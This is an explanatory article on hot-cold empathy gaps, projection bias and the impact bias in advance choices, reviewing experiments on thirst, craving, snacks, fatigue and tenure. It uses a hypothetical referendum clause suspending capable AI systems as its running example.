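# Hot-cold empathy gaps and affective forecasting errors in advance choices

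## Advance choices and the states people make them in

An advance choice is a decision made now about what should happen if a stated condition arises later. People make such choices about retirement savings, medical care at the end of life and what governments should do in emergencies. They usually make them while calm, but many of the conditions they plan for are alarming. Psychologists and behavioural economists have found that calm people are poor at predicting what they will want once they are afraid, in pain or about to lose something. An advance choice may therefore no longer suit the person who made it when it takes effect.

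In a constructed example, the citizens of a country approve a suspension clause by referendum in a calm year. The clause suspends the most capable AI systems for 90 days if an official body confirms that a defined dangerous event has occurred. Some years later, the body confirms one. Would the citizens who approved the clause still want it on that day?

Some people who voted for the clause might want it more than ever, because the event has frightened them. Others who voted for it might want it lifted by the evening, because the clinic or firm they depend on has stopped working. The calm preference is what a person wants when committing, and the later preference is what the same person wants when the condition arises. The example is awkward because the event that triggers the clause is also likely to end the calm in which people voted for it. A family that books a summer holiday in winter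 also faces a change of season, but the booking does not cause the summer heat.

### Cold and hot states

A person is in a hot state when a strong emotion or bodily drive is active, such as fear, pain, craving or the prospect of loss, and in a cold, calm state when none is. "Emotion" here has the broad sense used in *Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013), which covers moods, particular emotions such as embarrassment, drives such as hunger and thirst, and pain and craving. The paper also treats owners' reluctance to part with what they own as an emotional state that non-owners do not share. This matters for the suspension clause because people who use AI systems every day have something to lose when a suspension begins.

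The behavioural economist George Loewenstein calls the forces behind hot states "visceral factors". *Out of Control* (Loewenstein, 1996) defines them by two features. They are pleasant or, more often, unpleasant in themselves, and they change how desirable other things are. Hunger, for example, is unpleasant and makes food more attractive, and fear does the same for escape. A strong visceral factor also narrows attention. People will give up almost anything else for what brings relief, want it immediately, and think less about others. In Loewenstein's account, this impatience is specific to what would bring relief. A hungry person becomes short-sighted about food but probably not about money, unless the money can buy food.

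Hot and cold are the ends of a scale, which Loewenstein illustrates with sleepiness. Someone who is slightly sleepy sensibly leaves work early. Someone who knows how hard it will be to get up puts the alarm clock across the room. At the extreme, people fall asleep at the wheel without deciding to.

So a decision made in a hot state is not necessarily bad. Loewenstein says it makes good sense to take painkillers when in pain, and it would also make sense for a citizen to fear a real danger. In Social Science Space's *George Loewenstein on Hot and Cold Affect* (2022), he says we make our worst mistakes in a cold state, because then "we just can't imagine how we would behave" in a hot one.

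### Four kinds of advance choice

Advance choices differ in who carries them out and in what happens if the chooser later objects.

The loosest kind of advance choice is a plan that can be revised. A household that agrees to leave at the first flood warning can still stay when the warning comes. *Dynamic Choice* (2007), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that it is rational to keep to a plan so long as nothing is wrong with it, even when one's preference at the moment is to do something else. People can also make a plan harder to abandon. The entry gives the example of a worker who keeps failing to save and joins a scheme that deposits part of each pay packet in a retirement fund. She can still change her mind, but she must pay a penalty for withdrawals and give a month's notice to leave.

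An instruction to others leaves the decision to someone else. The standard case is the advance directive, a document that records a person's medical choices for a time when they cannot make them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives an example: "Do not prolong my life if I enter persistent vegetative state." A patient in that state has no wishes that conflict with the directive. Dementia is a harder case because a patient who can no longer make medical decisions may still have strong wishes.

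A self-binding directive goes further and asks others to override the chooser's later objections. Its model is Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin), who wanted to hear the Sirens sing but knew their song would lure him into danger, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to resist his attempts to get free. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* describes the psychiatric version, the Ulysses contract, in which a patient consents in advance to involuntary treatment in a future crisis and cannot withdraw that consent once the crisis begins.

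Many people make a conditional law such as the suspension clause, officials carry it out, and it binds even those who voted against it or were too young to vote. How firmly it binds depends on the rules for repeal. If the legislature can repeal the clause by simple majority in an afternoon, the clause is close to a revisable plan. If repeal needs a second referendum that takes four months to organise, the country has in effect bound itself, because the 90 days will be over before anyone can vote.

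These differences affect what counts as failure. In *Predicting Hunger*, a study of advance food choices, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) start from the principle that the preferences that should count are those that prevail when the consequences arrive. This is hard to dispute for food, since there is little point in ordering a lunch that one will not want at lunchtime. Odysseus would have rejected the principle, because he had himself tied up to defeat a later preference, and his struggling against the ropes showed that he had judged himself correctly. Voters in a referendum can be of both sorts. Some approve the suspension clause because they expect to want a suspension when the event comes, and others because they expect to lose their nerve and want the law to hold them to the suspension. If the public turns against the clause on the day, only the first group has mispredicted what it would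 want.

### What people may mispredict

Anyone who makes an advance choice is making a forecast about themselves. They may be wrong about what they will feel, prefer, do, or tolerate.

Loewenstein and Schkade (1997), in *Wouldn't It Be Nice?*, mention two everyday errors. The belief that one could live the good life if only one's income were 10% higher is a mistake about feelings, and the belief that one can "eat just one chip" is a mistake about what one will do. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, give an example of a mistake about preferences, in which a diner orders too much at the start of a meal and no longer wants it by the end. The diner is in a hot state when ordering and a cold one later, so people can make such errors when predicting from hot to cold as well as from cold to hot.

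People generally want what they think will make them feel better, but a forecast can be right about their feelings and wrong about their preferences, or the reverse. Van Boven and colleagues point out that understanding someone in a different emotional situation requires predicting both which emotions the situation will evoke and how those emotions will change what the person wants and does. A voter might foresee exactly how frightened she will be and still have little idea how the fear will affect her vote. People tend to overestimate how intense their feelings will be and to underestimate how far emotion will shift their preferences and behaviour. Van Boven and colleagues think these errors only appear to contradict each other, and that what a researcher finds depends partly on which of the two predictions is measured.

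The line between preferring and doing is more contested. Many economists have treated a preference as a summary of what a person chooses, so nobody can prefer one thing and do another. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) reject this in *Preference Change* and treat a preference as a mental state that compares two options and, in favourable conditions, causes a choice. Their view fits hot states better. Loewenstein describes addicts who know, in one sense, that taking the drug is wrong but take it anyway, and it would be strange to say that they have simply changed their opinion about drugs.

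There are three forecasts to check for the suspension clause. Citizens may misjudge how afraid they will be when the official body makes its announcement, whether they will want the systems off or on once they are afraid, and what they can put up with. For example, a man may still think the suspension is right in its seventh week but look for a way around it because his mother's treatment has been delayed.

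### Why a preference may differ when the event comes

Suppose a citizen approved the clause but opposes it on the day. There are at least three possible explanations. She may have learned something, she may be in a passing emotional state, or her values or circumstances may have changed permanently.

A numerical example helps distinguish these. Decision theorists model a choice under uncertainty by giving each outcome a number for how much the person cares about it, weighting the numbers by probability and comparing the totals. Suppose a suspension would mean a certain loss of 10 units for the citizen. If the systems keep running, there is a probability *p* of a disaster that would mean a loss of 50 units, and the suspension would prevent it. She then prefers the suspension whenever 50*p* > 10, or *p* > 0.2. In the calm year she supposes that a confirmed event would put *p* at 0.3. The expected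 loss from carrying on would then be 15, which is more than the 10 from a suspension, so she votes yes.

New information changes *p*. If investigators trace the event to a fault that engineers have already repaired, she may lower *p* to 0.1. Carrying on then has an expected loss of only 5, so she would rather keep the systems running. What she cares about has not changed. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate this with two lottery tickets. A person is indifferent between them until she learns which one will win. She then clearly prefers that one, although she wanted a winning ticket all along.

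A passing emotional state changes the weights. With *p* still at 0.3, the prospect of losing services she relies on may make the suspension feel like a cost of 20, more than the 15. When she calms down, it feels like 10 again. Fear of the systems could have the opposite effect by making the disaster feel like a cost of 100.

A lasting change shifts the weights, and they stay shifted. Since the referendum she may have built a business around the systems, so that a suspension really is a loss of 20 to her and will still be one next year. Or she may have come to care about different things, like the person in Strohmaier and Messerli's example who wanted to be a firefighter as a child and now prefers to work as a tax accountant.

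Only the passing emotional state can produce a hot-cold empathy gap in the strict sense, in which people underestimate how much a state they are not in would change their preferences and behaviour. The gap is the error in the forecast, not the change of preference itself. If the voter expected the suspension to feel like a loss of 12 when the moment came, and it feels like a loss of 20, she has underestimated the effect of the hot state. If she expected 20 and approved the clause anyway because she trusted her calm judgement more, she has made no error of prediction.

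In practice the categories overlap. Emotion can alter *p* as well as the weights. Van Boven and colleagues note that emotional arousal can make outcomes that match the emotion seem more likely. A frightened citizen may put the chance of disaster at 0.6 without having learned anything, and she will probably think she is judging the evidence. Even without emotion, people who have learned how something turned out underestimate how much the knowledge has altered their view, and think the outcome was more obvious beforehand than it was. A citizen who now opposes the clause because of what the investigators found may come to believe that she had doubts when she voted.

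Speed does not reliably distinguish a passing state from a lasting change in values either. Loewenstein separates visceral factors from tastes partly because visceral factors come and go with outside circumstances, while tastes change slowly, through experience and reflection, and stay changed. That holds for hunger, but Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes that changes in what we value can be gradual or abrupt and long-lasting or short-lived, and nothing prevents a change from being both abrupt and permanent. Someone who lives through a disaster may have different priorities after the first week and keep them for life, even though that week may feel to them much like a fright that will pass.

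A real emergency would usually bring all three kinds of change together. By the time the official body confirms the event, the country has had several years to grow more dependent on AI systems or more wary of them. The announcement then informs and frightens people at the same time. The simplest way to separate these two effects would be to ask people again once they are calm. If their preference goes back to what it was, though they have learned nothing further, the emotional state probably caused the change. But the suspension starts on the day of the announcement, so anyone who wants to stop it has to decide while still afraid.

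## The hot-cold empathy gap and the projection bias model

A citizen who votes on the suspension clause in a calm year has to imagine being afraid, and one who wants to lift the suspension on its second day has to imagine being calm again. Loewenstein claims that both will underestimate the change. He called this error an empathy gap because people seem to have the same trouble understanding their own future selves that they have understanding strangers. For a calm person, predicting what she will want when frightened is much like guessing what some other frightened person wants.

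### A gap in both directions

In the cold-to-hot gap, someone without a drive underestimates what the drive will do. Read and van Leeuwen give the familiar example of people who believe after a huge dinner that they will never be able to eat again, some of whom announce that they will skip breakfast. In the hot-to-cold gap, someone who feels a drive overestimates how much it will affect them later. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which some shoppers ate a muffin before entering a supermarket and others did not. Items that were not on the shopping list made up 34% of purchases for the muffin eaters and 51% for the hungry shoppers, who bought as if they would stay hungry. An older supermarket study had also linked hunger to overbuying, but only among shoppers who were not obese; obese shoppers showed the reverse.

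People in a hot state also underestimate how much the state is affecting them, so they take their present preferences to be settled. A frightened citizen may be sure she will still want the systems off next month.

Researchers have demonstrated the hot-to-cold gap less often than the cold-to-hot gap. Van Boven and colleagues suspect this is because researchers choose to study problems such as addiction and sexual risk-taking, in which a calm person fails to foresee a hot state. Another reason, according to Read and van Leeuwen, is that people spend little of their lives in hot states and are usually too absorbed in the present to plan during them. Emergencies are an exception, because legislators and voters in a frightened country may have to make decisions that will hold for months.

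The same error affects how people understand the past and one another. Someone who has calmed down underestimates how strongly pain or hunger influenced what he did earlier. Van Boven and colleagues argue that we predict other people by first asking what we would do in their place and then adjusting for how they differ from us. In one of their studies, participants read about three hikers who had gone without food for several days, and 79% mentioned that they had imagined themselves in the hikers' position. Any mistake about oneself then carries over into the prediction about others. This matters in a referendum because a voter has to guess what her fellow citizens will tolerate as well as what she will.

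Repeated exposure can also produce the gap. Van Boven and colleagues report a study in which people copied out a mildly funny joke either once or five times. Those who copied it five times found it less funny, and they also expected people hearing it for the first time to find it less funny. They were now in a cold state, and their predictions no longer reflected their own first reaction. Officials who have sat through many false alarms might misjudge a newly frightened public in the same way.

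### How an emotion changes a person

Van Boven and colleagues distinguish four ways emotion changes how people think and act. One is that it narrows attention, an effect Loewenstein attributes to visceral factors. Emotion also shrinks psychological distance, the sense of how far away something is. People feel closer to events that arouse them and judge threatening objects to be physically nearer than harmless ones.

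Emotion also affects construal, or how people interpret what they see and remember. A sad person recalls sad things more easily and finds other people's smiles less genuine. Finally, emotion changes people's inclinations before they have weighed their options. Anger makes them surer of their conclusions and readier to act, usually against whatever made them angry, while sorrow makes them passive and fear makes them want to escape.

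A calm person trying to foresee these changes has to imagine paying attention to different things, which is hard and perhaps impossible. Past experience helps less than one might expect, because people notice little of these processes even while they are happening. A frightened man does not notice that fear has made the danger look closer, so he cannot remember the change later and use it in a forecast.

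This account is plausible, but most of the experiments show only that predictions shift with the predictor's state, not which of the four routes is responsible. The most direct evidence concerns attention. In a study of embarrassment, people who faced a real public performance thought more about being judged, and less about the fee, than people who only imagined one.

### Thirst, craving, pain and fatigue

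Van Boven and Loewenstein ran their thirst experiment in 2003 at the entrance of a campus gym. They offered people who were about to exercise hard for at least 20 minutes a bottle of water in return for filling in a short survey. A random half completed it before exercising and the other half afterwards. The survey described three hikers lost in the Colorado woods without food or water. Participants said whether hunger or thirst would be more unpleasant for the hikers, and for themselves in the hikers' place. They also said whether they would more regret not packing water or not packing food.

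Before exercise, 61% of participants thought that thirst would bother them more than hunger, compared with 92% after exercise. For the hikers, the figures were 57% and 88%. The share who expected more regret over the missing water rose from 61% to 88% for themselves and from 52% to 82% for the hikers. In Van Boven and Loewenstein's statistical analysis, participants' own thirst was related to their predictions about the hikers only through their predictions about themselves, as the two-step account implies. Nobody was actually lost in the woods, so the experiment cannot establish whether the thirsty or the unthirsty group predicted better, but they could not both be right because they were judging the same situation.

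In *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers*, Sayette, Loewenstein and colleagues (2008) assigned 98 smokers to three conditions. One group predicted, while craving a cigarette, how much they would value smoking when craving again in a second session. Another group made the same prediction while their craving was low. A comparison group attended only a high-craving session. Although all of them smoked regularly and were familiar with craving, those who predicted in a cold state underestimated how much they would value smoking, unlike those who predicted while craving. Van Boven and colleagues describe a similar result among heroin addicts in treatment. Patients who had just received their maintenance dose placed less value on getting an extra dose five days later than patients who were about to receive theirs.

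The best-known experiments on pain and fatigue concern past behaviour. In *Visceral Drives in Retrospect* (Nordgren, van der Pligt and van Harreveld, 2006), participants took a memory test while painfully cold water hindered their performance, and later explained how they had done. Those who were exposed to the ice water again while explaining took proper account of the pain. Those who were free of pain underestimated its effect and attributed more of their performance to other causes. Tired and rested people differed in the same way, and the pattern held when participants judged someone else's behaviour. Participants could not correct for their current state even when told to. People who blamed a poor result on their own character were also less satisfied with it than people who blamed the pain or tiredness.

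Nordgren and colleagues applied the empathy gap to public policy in experiments published in 2011. Participants judged three interrogation methods: cold, sleep deprivation and solitary confinement. Those who were feeling a mild version of the distress a method causes were more likely to call it torture and to want it forbidden. The people who write interrogation rules are almost never cold, exhausted or isolated at the time, so they probably underestimate the pain these methods cause. The experiments don't show, however, that the participants in discomfort were right about what the law should allow.

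### Feedback that did not carry over

Hunger and tiredness recur daily, so one would expect adults to have learned how these states affect them. Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning (2003) tested whether people could learn from prompt, accurate feedback with money at stake. Some participants owned a small object, such as a coffee mug, and named the lowest price they would accept for it. Others acted as buyers' agents and made offers. The agents did not share the owners' reluctance to sell, and at first they offered too little. Over four rounds, each with a randomly chosen owner, the agents raised their offers while the owners' prices did not change.

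The experimenters then opened a new market for a different object of similar retail value. The agents' first offers dropped back to well below the owners' prices, and they had to start again. If they had learned that people dislike giving up what they own, these offers should have been about as high as their last ones for the mug. They seem to have learned what a mug sells for, but nothing about how ownership affects the price people demand.

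This is a single experiment on one kind of state, and there is some contrary evidence. *Projection Bias in Effort Choices* (Kaufmann, 2021) cites work by Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann in which participants became less overoptimistic after predicting their own behaviour and receiving feedback. That work studied impatience rather than hot states, and participants made similar predictions repeatedly. A country that has practised for floods may therefore have learned about floods and little else, and events serious enough to trigger the suspension clause should be too rare to practise on.

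### The projection bias model

The psychological account gives the direction of the error but not its size. For that, Loewenstein and colleagues wrote down a formula in 2003:

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′)

Here *c* is what the person will consume, which can be any experience that affects well-being, such as eating a snack, undergoing dialysis or living next to a noisy road. Her state at that time will be *s*, and her state now, as she makes the prediction, is *s′*. The function *u* gives her true utility, or how good the experience is in a given state, and *ũ* is the utility she predicts. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures the bias. If α is 0, she predicts correctly. If α is 1, she expects her future tastes to be exactly her present ones. For values in between, she correctly predicts the direction in which her tastes will change but underestimates the size of the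 change by a fraction α.

The voter in the earlier numerical example feels the suspension as a loss of 10 while she is calm and 20 on the day, and carrying on without it has an expected loss of 15. While calm, she predicts that the suspension will feel like a loss of (1 − α) × 20 + α × 10, or 20 − 10α. If α is 0.8, she predicts a loss of 12 and wrongly expects to still want the suspension on the day. If α is 0.4, she predicts 16, which is still too low but above 15, so she correctly foresees that she will want the suspension lifted. She mispredicts her preference only if α is above 0.5. A biased forecast of feelings therefore leads to a mistaken choice mainly when the options are close.

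Projection bias covers more kinds of change than the empathy gap does. Loewenstein and colleagues apply it to slow changes, such as getting used to a higher standard of living, as well as to hunger and craving. The empathy gap applies only to emotional states and drives, but it also includes judgements about the past, which the projection bias formula does not cover.

The model's inventors point out some of its limits. A single α would mean that a person who is neither thirsty nor addicted is as bad at imagining thirst as at imagining a craving for cocaine. Loewenstein and colleagues doubted this in an earlier version of the paper, which gave a more general definition requiring only that the prediction fall between present and future tastes. Even this looser definition fails for noise. People expect to get used to noise, but some studies have found that they become more irritated by it. People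 in those studies predicted the wrong direction of change, which no value of α between 0 and 1 can represent. It is unclear whether an alarming public event is more like hunger or more like noise, since few people know from experience how their wishes would change over a suspension lasting weeks.

### The snack experiment worked through

Read and van Leeuwen's study of food choices remains the clearest illustration of the formula. The researchers offered 200 employees of banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university in Amsterdam a free snack, either fruit or something less healthy such as a chocolate bar or crisps, to be delivered a week later. Each employee chose either late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry, or just after lunch, and knew at which of these times the snack would arrive. This produced four groups of 50. When the researchers returned a week later,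 they told everyone they could have any snack, whatever they had chosen before.

| State when choosing in advance | State expected at delivery | Unhealthy snack chosen a week ahead | Unhealthy snack taken on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Hungry | Sated | 42% | 82% |
| Sated | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Sated | Sated | 26% | 70% |

Read and van Leeuwen's counts of how many people switched give the percentages for the day itself, but this estimate of α doesn't use them. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest treating the groups whose state did not change as showing true preferences, which are then 78% for hungry people and 26% for sated people, a difference of 52 points. Employees who were hungry and expected to be sated should have come down to 26%, but only came down to 42%. The formula is then 42 = (1 − α) × 26 + α × 78, so α is 16/52, or about 0.31. Employees who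 were sated and expected to be hungry should have gone up to 78%, but only reached 56%, so their α is 22/52, or about 0.42.

On these figures, both groups foresaw more than half of the change. The gap looks slightly larger from cold to hot, but with 50 people in each group, each value of α has a margin of error of roughly ±0.3. Read and van Leeuwen also found no reliable difference between the two directions. The original paper's figures are slightly inconsistent, as one table implies 44% rather than 42% for the employees who were hungry when choosing and sated later, which would raise their α to 0.35.

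A more serious difficulty is that these figures are shares of choices, used in place of utilities. Suppose an employee prefers crisps to fruit by 6 units when hungry, and fruit to crisps by 2 units when sated. With an α of 0.31, while hungry she predicts that after lunch she will prefer crisps by 0.69 × (−2) + 0.31 × 6, or about 0.5 units. She orders crisps and later regrets it. A colleague with the same preference when hungry, but who prefers fruit by 4 units when sated, predicts a preference for fruit of about 0.9 units and orders fruit. Both have the same bias, but it affects the percentages only through the first employee, because only her choice changes. The share who choose wrongly depends on how many people are close to indifferent, so an α estimated from shares may be higher or lower than the α in their predicted utilities.

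The last column of the table shows that even people who chose and ate in the same state took more unhealthy snacks on the day than they had ordered (92% against 78% when hungry, 70% against 26% when sated). Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate, rather than to an empathy gap. Someone who is hungry when choosing for a time when she will also be hungry can judge by how she feels now. In their example, a healthy option brings 25 units of benefit at first and 200 later, an unhealthy one brings 100 and 100, and the person counts any future benefit at half its value. When the food is in front of her, the healthy option is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and the unhealthy one 100 + 50 = 150, so she takes the unhealthy one. A week ahead, all the benefits are in the future and the totals are 112.5 and 100, so she orders the healthy option,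 even though she is just as hungry then as when she later takes the unhealthy one.

The estimate of α depends on treating the week-ahead choices as the right measure of what people want. If the choices made on the day were the measure instead, the α for hungry choosers would make no sense, because their 42% is below both of the rates observed on the day, 70% and 92%. There is a case for using the week-ahead choices, but doing so requires a decision about which preference counts, and the experiment does not settle that.

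Present bias could also turn some citizens against the suspension clause, even if they had not misjudged their fear. The burdens of a suspension start on the first day, while its benefit, avoiding a disaster, comes later if at all.

### Tests with tiring work

Later experiments replaced food with dull work, which lets researchers control how tired people are and pay them for accurate predictions. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) had 100 participants decide over seven weeks how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. Participants wanted 10 to 12% fewer tasks for immediate work than for any future date, which again shows present bias. They also wanted 4 to 12% fewer tasks when they decided just after doing some of the work, which Augenblick and Rabin treat as evidence of projection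 bias. Both effects appeared in the same people and can be measured separately.

Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2021), in *An Experiment on Interpersonal Projection Bias*, recruited 1,566 people online to count symbols in a grid, in rounds of about 75 seconds each. Workers were fresh after 5 rounds and tired after 20. Each stated the largest number of additional rounds they would do for a fixed bonus. The computer then drew a number at random. If it was below the stated number, the worker did that many rounds and received the bonus. Otherwise the worker did no more rounds and received no bonus, so answering honestly was in the worker's interest. Fresh workers were willing to do 10.6 rounds per dollar and tired workers 6.8.

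After 5 rounds, one group of 298 workers predicted how many extra rounds they would accept after 20. They predicted 22.1 on average but accepted 17.0, an overestimate of about 30%. Nearly a third (93) overestimated by more than five rounds and lost a bonus as a result. Not all of this error is projection, since these workers had never done 20 rounds and may not have known how tedious the task would become. The true error may also have been larger, because the bonus for accurate predictions gave workers a reason to stick to what they had said.

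Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch could rule out ignorance more convincingly when other participants predicted what the average worker would accept. While fresh themselves, 223 people guessed the willingness of fresh workers and were almost exactly right. They then did 15 more rounds and answered the same question again. This time their guesses were about 19% lower, although they had learned nothing new about the fresh workers, who had answered after only 5 rounds. The number of guesses close enough to earn a bonus fell by about a quarter. This is probably the best evidence of projection in any of these experiments, because the same people guessed in both states and were right the first time.

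In first guesses alone, tired people underestimated fresh workers by about 21%, and fresh people overestimated tired workers by about 50%. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch attributed about half of that overestimate to uncertainty about the task. They concluded that people project more when predicting others than when predicting themselves. The abstract of the published version, *Failures in Forecasting* (*Management Science*, 2024), mentions this comparison but not its result.

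They also compare their results with earlier estimates. A study by Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang of catalogue orders for winter clothing put α between 0.31 and 0.50, and Augenblick and Rabin's data give 0.27 to 0.53. These estimates and the snack figures agree less closely than their apparent range of a quarter to a half suggests, because some of the numbers measure different things. The 21% error is a percentage of the true answer, while α is a share of the distance between two states. In the experiment that produced the 21% figure, the tired predictors' first guess about fresh workers was 8.4 rounds per dollar, which is more than halfway from the fresh workers' 10.6 down to the tired workers' 6.8. Calculated the same way as for the snacks, α would be nearly 0.6, though this is a rough figure because the fresh and tired workers were answering for different bonuses.

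Kaufmann models what projection bias does to someone who can keep changing her plans. In his example, Anna, a student with an α of 0.5, has an exam tomorrow. Each hour of study is worth 3 units to her, and the unpleasantness of the next moment of work equals the number of hours she has already done. She should stop after three hours, when the unpleasantness equals the benefit. At the start of the day she is fresh, anticipates only half of the coming tedium and plans to work for six hours. After two hours she plans to stop at four. After three she stops, as she should, although she had not planned to. If she had committed in the morning to six hours, 18 units of tedium would have cancelled out the 18 units of benefit, whereas stopping at three leaves her 4.5 units better off.

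A plan made while calm or rested is therefore not necessarily wiser than a decision made on the spot, but Kaufmann does not conclude that people should always decide on the spot. If Anna had two subjects to revise, she would spend too long on the first because she would overestimate how long she was going to work on the second. And when a worker becomes more productive from one day to the next, abandoning yesterday's plan takes her further from the best plan.

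### How firm the evidence is

Most of the classic experiments compare different people in different states. One group of gym-goers answered before exercise and another answered after, and Read and van Leeuwen used the choices of hungry employees to infer what sated employees would have chosen when hungry. Random assignment makes such comparisons fair on average, but they cannot show how many individuals are biased or by how much. An average shift of 16 points could come from a small bias in nearly everyone or a large one in a few people. The smoking study and the experiments with tiring work give better evidence about individuals because they compare people's predictions with their own later choices or follow the same person from one state to another.

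The early samples were also small. The 98 smokers were split across three conditions, with about 33 in each, and a frequently cited study of how people value a mug before and after they own it had 13 to 22 people per group. Small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. The later work with 1,566 participants is therefore reassuring about tiredness, but it provides no direct evidence about thirst or craving.

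Van Boven and colleagues describe conceptual replications, which test the same idea by a different method. O'Brien and Ellsworth (2012) asked people who were either inside a university building or outdoors in the Michigan cold about a hiker lost in winter. Those outdoors were more likely to think that the cold would bother the hiker. In another version, participants ate salty snacks with or without water. Of those without water, 71% thought that thirst would be the hikers' main trouble, compared with 20% of those who drank water. The effect was much weaker when the hikers' political views opposed the participants' own (37% compared with 25%). People apparently do not use themselves as a guide to someone they regard as very different, even when the difference has nothing to do with thirst. Exact replications of the original thirst, craving and pain studies with large samples would be a stronger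 test.

Results on the projection of tastes onto other people have been less consistent. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch report that Engelmann and Strobel found in 2000 that people stopped overestimating how similar others were to them once they had information about others' choices. In 2012, Engelmann and Strobel attributed that result to how artificially easy it had been for participants to get the information. A later experiment by Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels found that the bias survived if people had to pay even a small cost to find out what others had chosen. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch also expected participants who took longer over the tasks to be more tired and to project more, but time taken made no difference.

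Outside the laboratory, the evidence comes mainly from purchases. Gülüm Taş, Maknoon and Rezaei (2026) include projection bias among the six biases in decisions about the future that they review in *Time's Influence*, published in the *Annual Review of Psychology*. They cite studies in which people ordered more winter clothes when it was cold and bought more outdoor cinema tickets and solar panels when it was sunny, although the weather that day has little to do with how useful a solar panel will be over 20 years. People were also willing to pay more for clean air if researchers asked on a polluted day. These are real decisions, some of them expensive, but a cold morning may also remind people that they need a coat, and it is difficult to tell from sales records whether buyers were reminded of a need or made a mistaken forecast.

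Researchers have studied projection bias less than present bias. Gülüm Taş and colleagues found 18 empirical studies of projection bias that met their criteria, compared with 78 of present bias. They suggest this is because projection bias is a newer idea and some biases are harder to isolate in an experiment. They searched for each bias by name, so they may have missed work that psychologists published under the term "empathy gap".

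## Errors in predicting feelings, and the dispute over the impact bias

Affective forecasting is predicting what one will feel after a future event. People usually predict correctly whether an event will feel good or bad. For example, nearly everyone knows that a weekend in Paris is more pleasant than an operation. They are worse at predicting how intense their feelings will be and how long they will last. Psychologists call overestimating either the intensity or the duration the impact bias, which looks like the opposite of the empathy gap.

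The impact bias could affect a vote on the suspension clause in either direction. One citizen might reject the clause because she overestimates how miserable she would be during 90 days without the systems. Another might approve it because he overestimates how bad he would feel if they kept running after a dangerous event.

### Intensity, duration and mood

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, distinguish how strongly people feel about an event while thinking about it from their general mood. The two can differ greatly. In one study they describe, people recorded their feelings in electronic diaries for several days, a few months before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and again a few months after. The entries were much the same both times, but when researchers asked people how they felt about the attacks, they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger.

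Duration is separate from intensity, because a strong feeling may fade quickly or return often. Suppose a woman's mood is 7 on a nine-point scale when she is thinking about other things and 2 when she is thinking about the suspension. If she thinks about the suspension for a tenth of her waking hours, her average mood is 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 2, or 6.5. If she predicts both ratings correctly but expects to think about the suspension half the time, she will predict an average of 4.5.

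### Tenure and an election

The best-known evidence for the impact bias comes from Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*. They asked 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas how happy they would be at various times after winning or being refused tenure, a permanent post. They compared these predictions with the happiness reported by 67 former assistant professors who had been through the decision in the previous ten years. In another study, they stopped 57 voters leaving a polling station during the 1994 election for governor of Texas, and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. All ratings ran from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy).

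| Outcome | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure granted, years 1–5 | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Tenure refused, years 1–5 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Tenure granted, years 6–10 | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Tenure refused, years 6–10 | 4.97 | 5.23 |
| Preferred candidate won, one month later | 4.90 | 4.40 |
| Preferred candidate lost, one month later | 4.07 | 5.33 |

The professors expected tenure to make a difference of about 2.5 points to their happiness in the first five years. The actual difference was about 0.5, too small to distinguish from chance. They expected to recover eventually from being denied tenure, and their forecasts for the later years were about right. The voters whose candidate lost had expected to be less happy a month later, but they were as happy as they had been on election day.

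These studies are small, and only seven of the professors had been refused tenure in the previous five years. The professors who made the forecasts were also not the ones who reported the outcomes, and those who would have minded a refusal most may have worked hardest to avoid one. The election study removes that problem by following the same people throughout, but its text and table give different numbers for how many of the 25 voters were on the losing side, 10 in one and 15 in the other.

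Dunn and Ashton-James (2008) found that people expected to feel worse about tragedies with more deaths, but the number of deaths made little difference to how they actually felt. Levine and colleagues calculated that people in three of Dunn and Ashton-James's experiments overestimated their feelings by 0.60 to 1.37 standard deviations. Psychologists usually count 0.2 as a small effect and 0.8 as a large one.

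### Coping and focus

Gilbert and colleagues list six possible causes of such errors, and later research has concentrated on two of them. One is immune neglect. People have many ways of making bad news bearable, such as finding excuses or deciding that they never wanted the thing anyway. Gilbert and colleagues call these a psychological immune system, and immune neglect is failing to allow for it when predicting feelings. They suspect that people overlook this system partly because it works best unnoticed, since someone who catches himself making excuses may no longer believe them.

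In one experiment, students applied for a job paying $25 by reading answers into a microphone. Some believed that a single business student would judge them on questions that had little to do with the job. Others believed that three business students would listen to relevant answers and reject an applicant only if all three independently found her unfit. Everyone then received a rejection letter. Beforehand, 39 of the students had predicted that a rejection would lower their happiness by about 2 points on a ten-point scale, both immediately and ten minutes later, whichever way the decision was made. Immediately after reading the letter, students with the fair panel were down by only 0.7 points and those with the unfair judge by 0.4. Ten minutes later, those with the unfair judge were back to where they had started, while those with the fair panel were down by 1.3.

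Gilbert and colleagues conclude that an unfair rejection is easier to explain away, and that the students did not foresee how much this would help. The conclusion rests on comparisons the researchers had planned, because the overall test was not significant. The students also overestimated how disappointed they would be in the first moments after the rejection, before they had much time to explain it away, so immune neglect is probably not the whole explanation.

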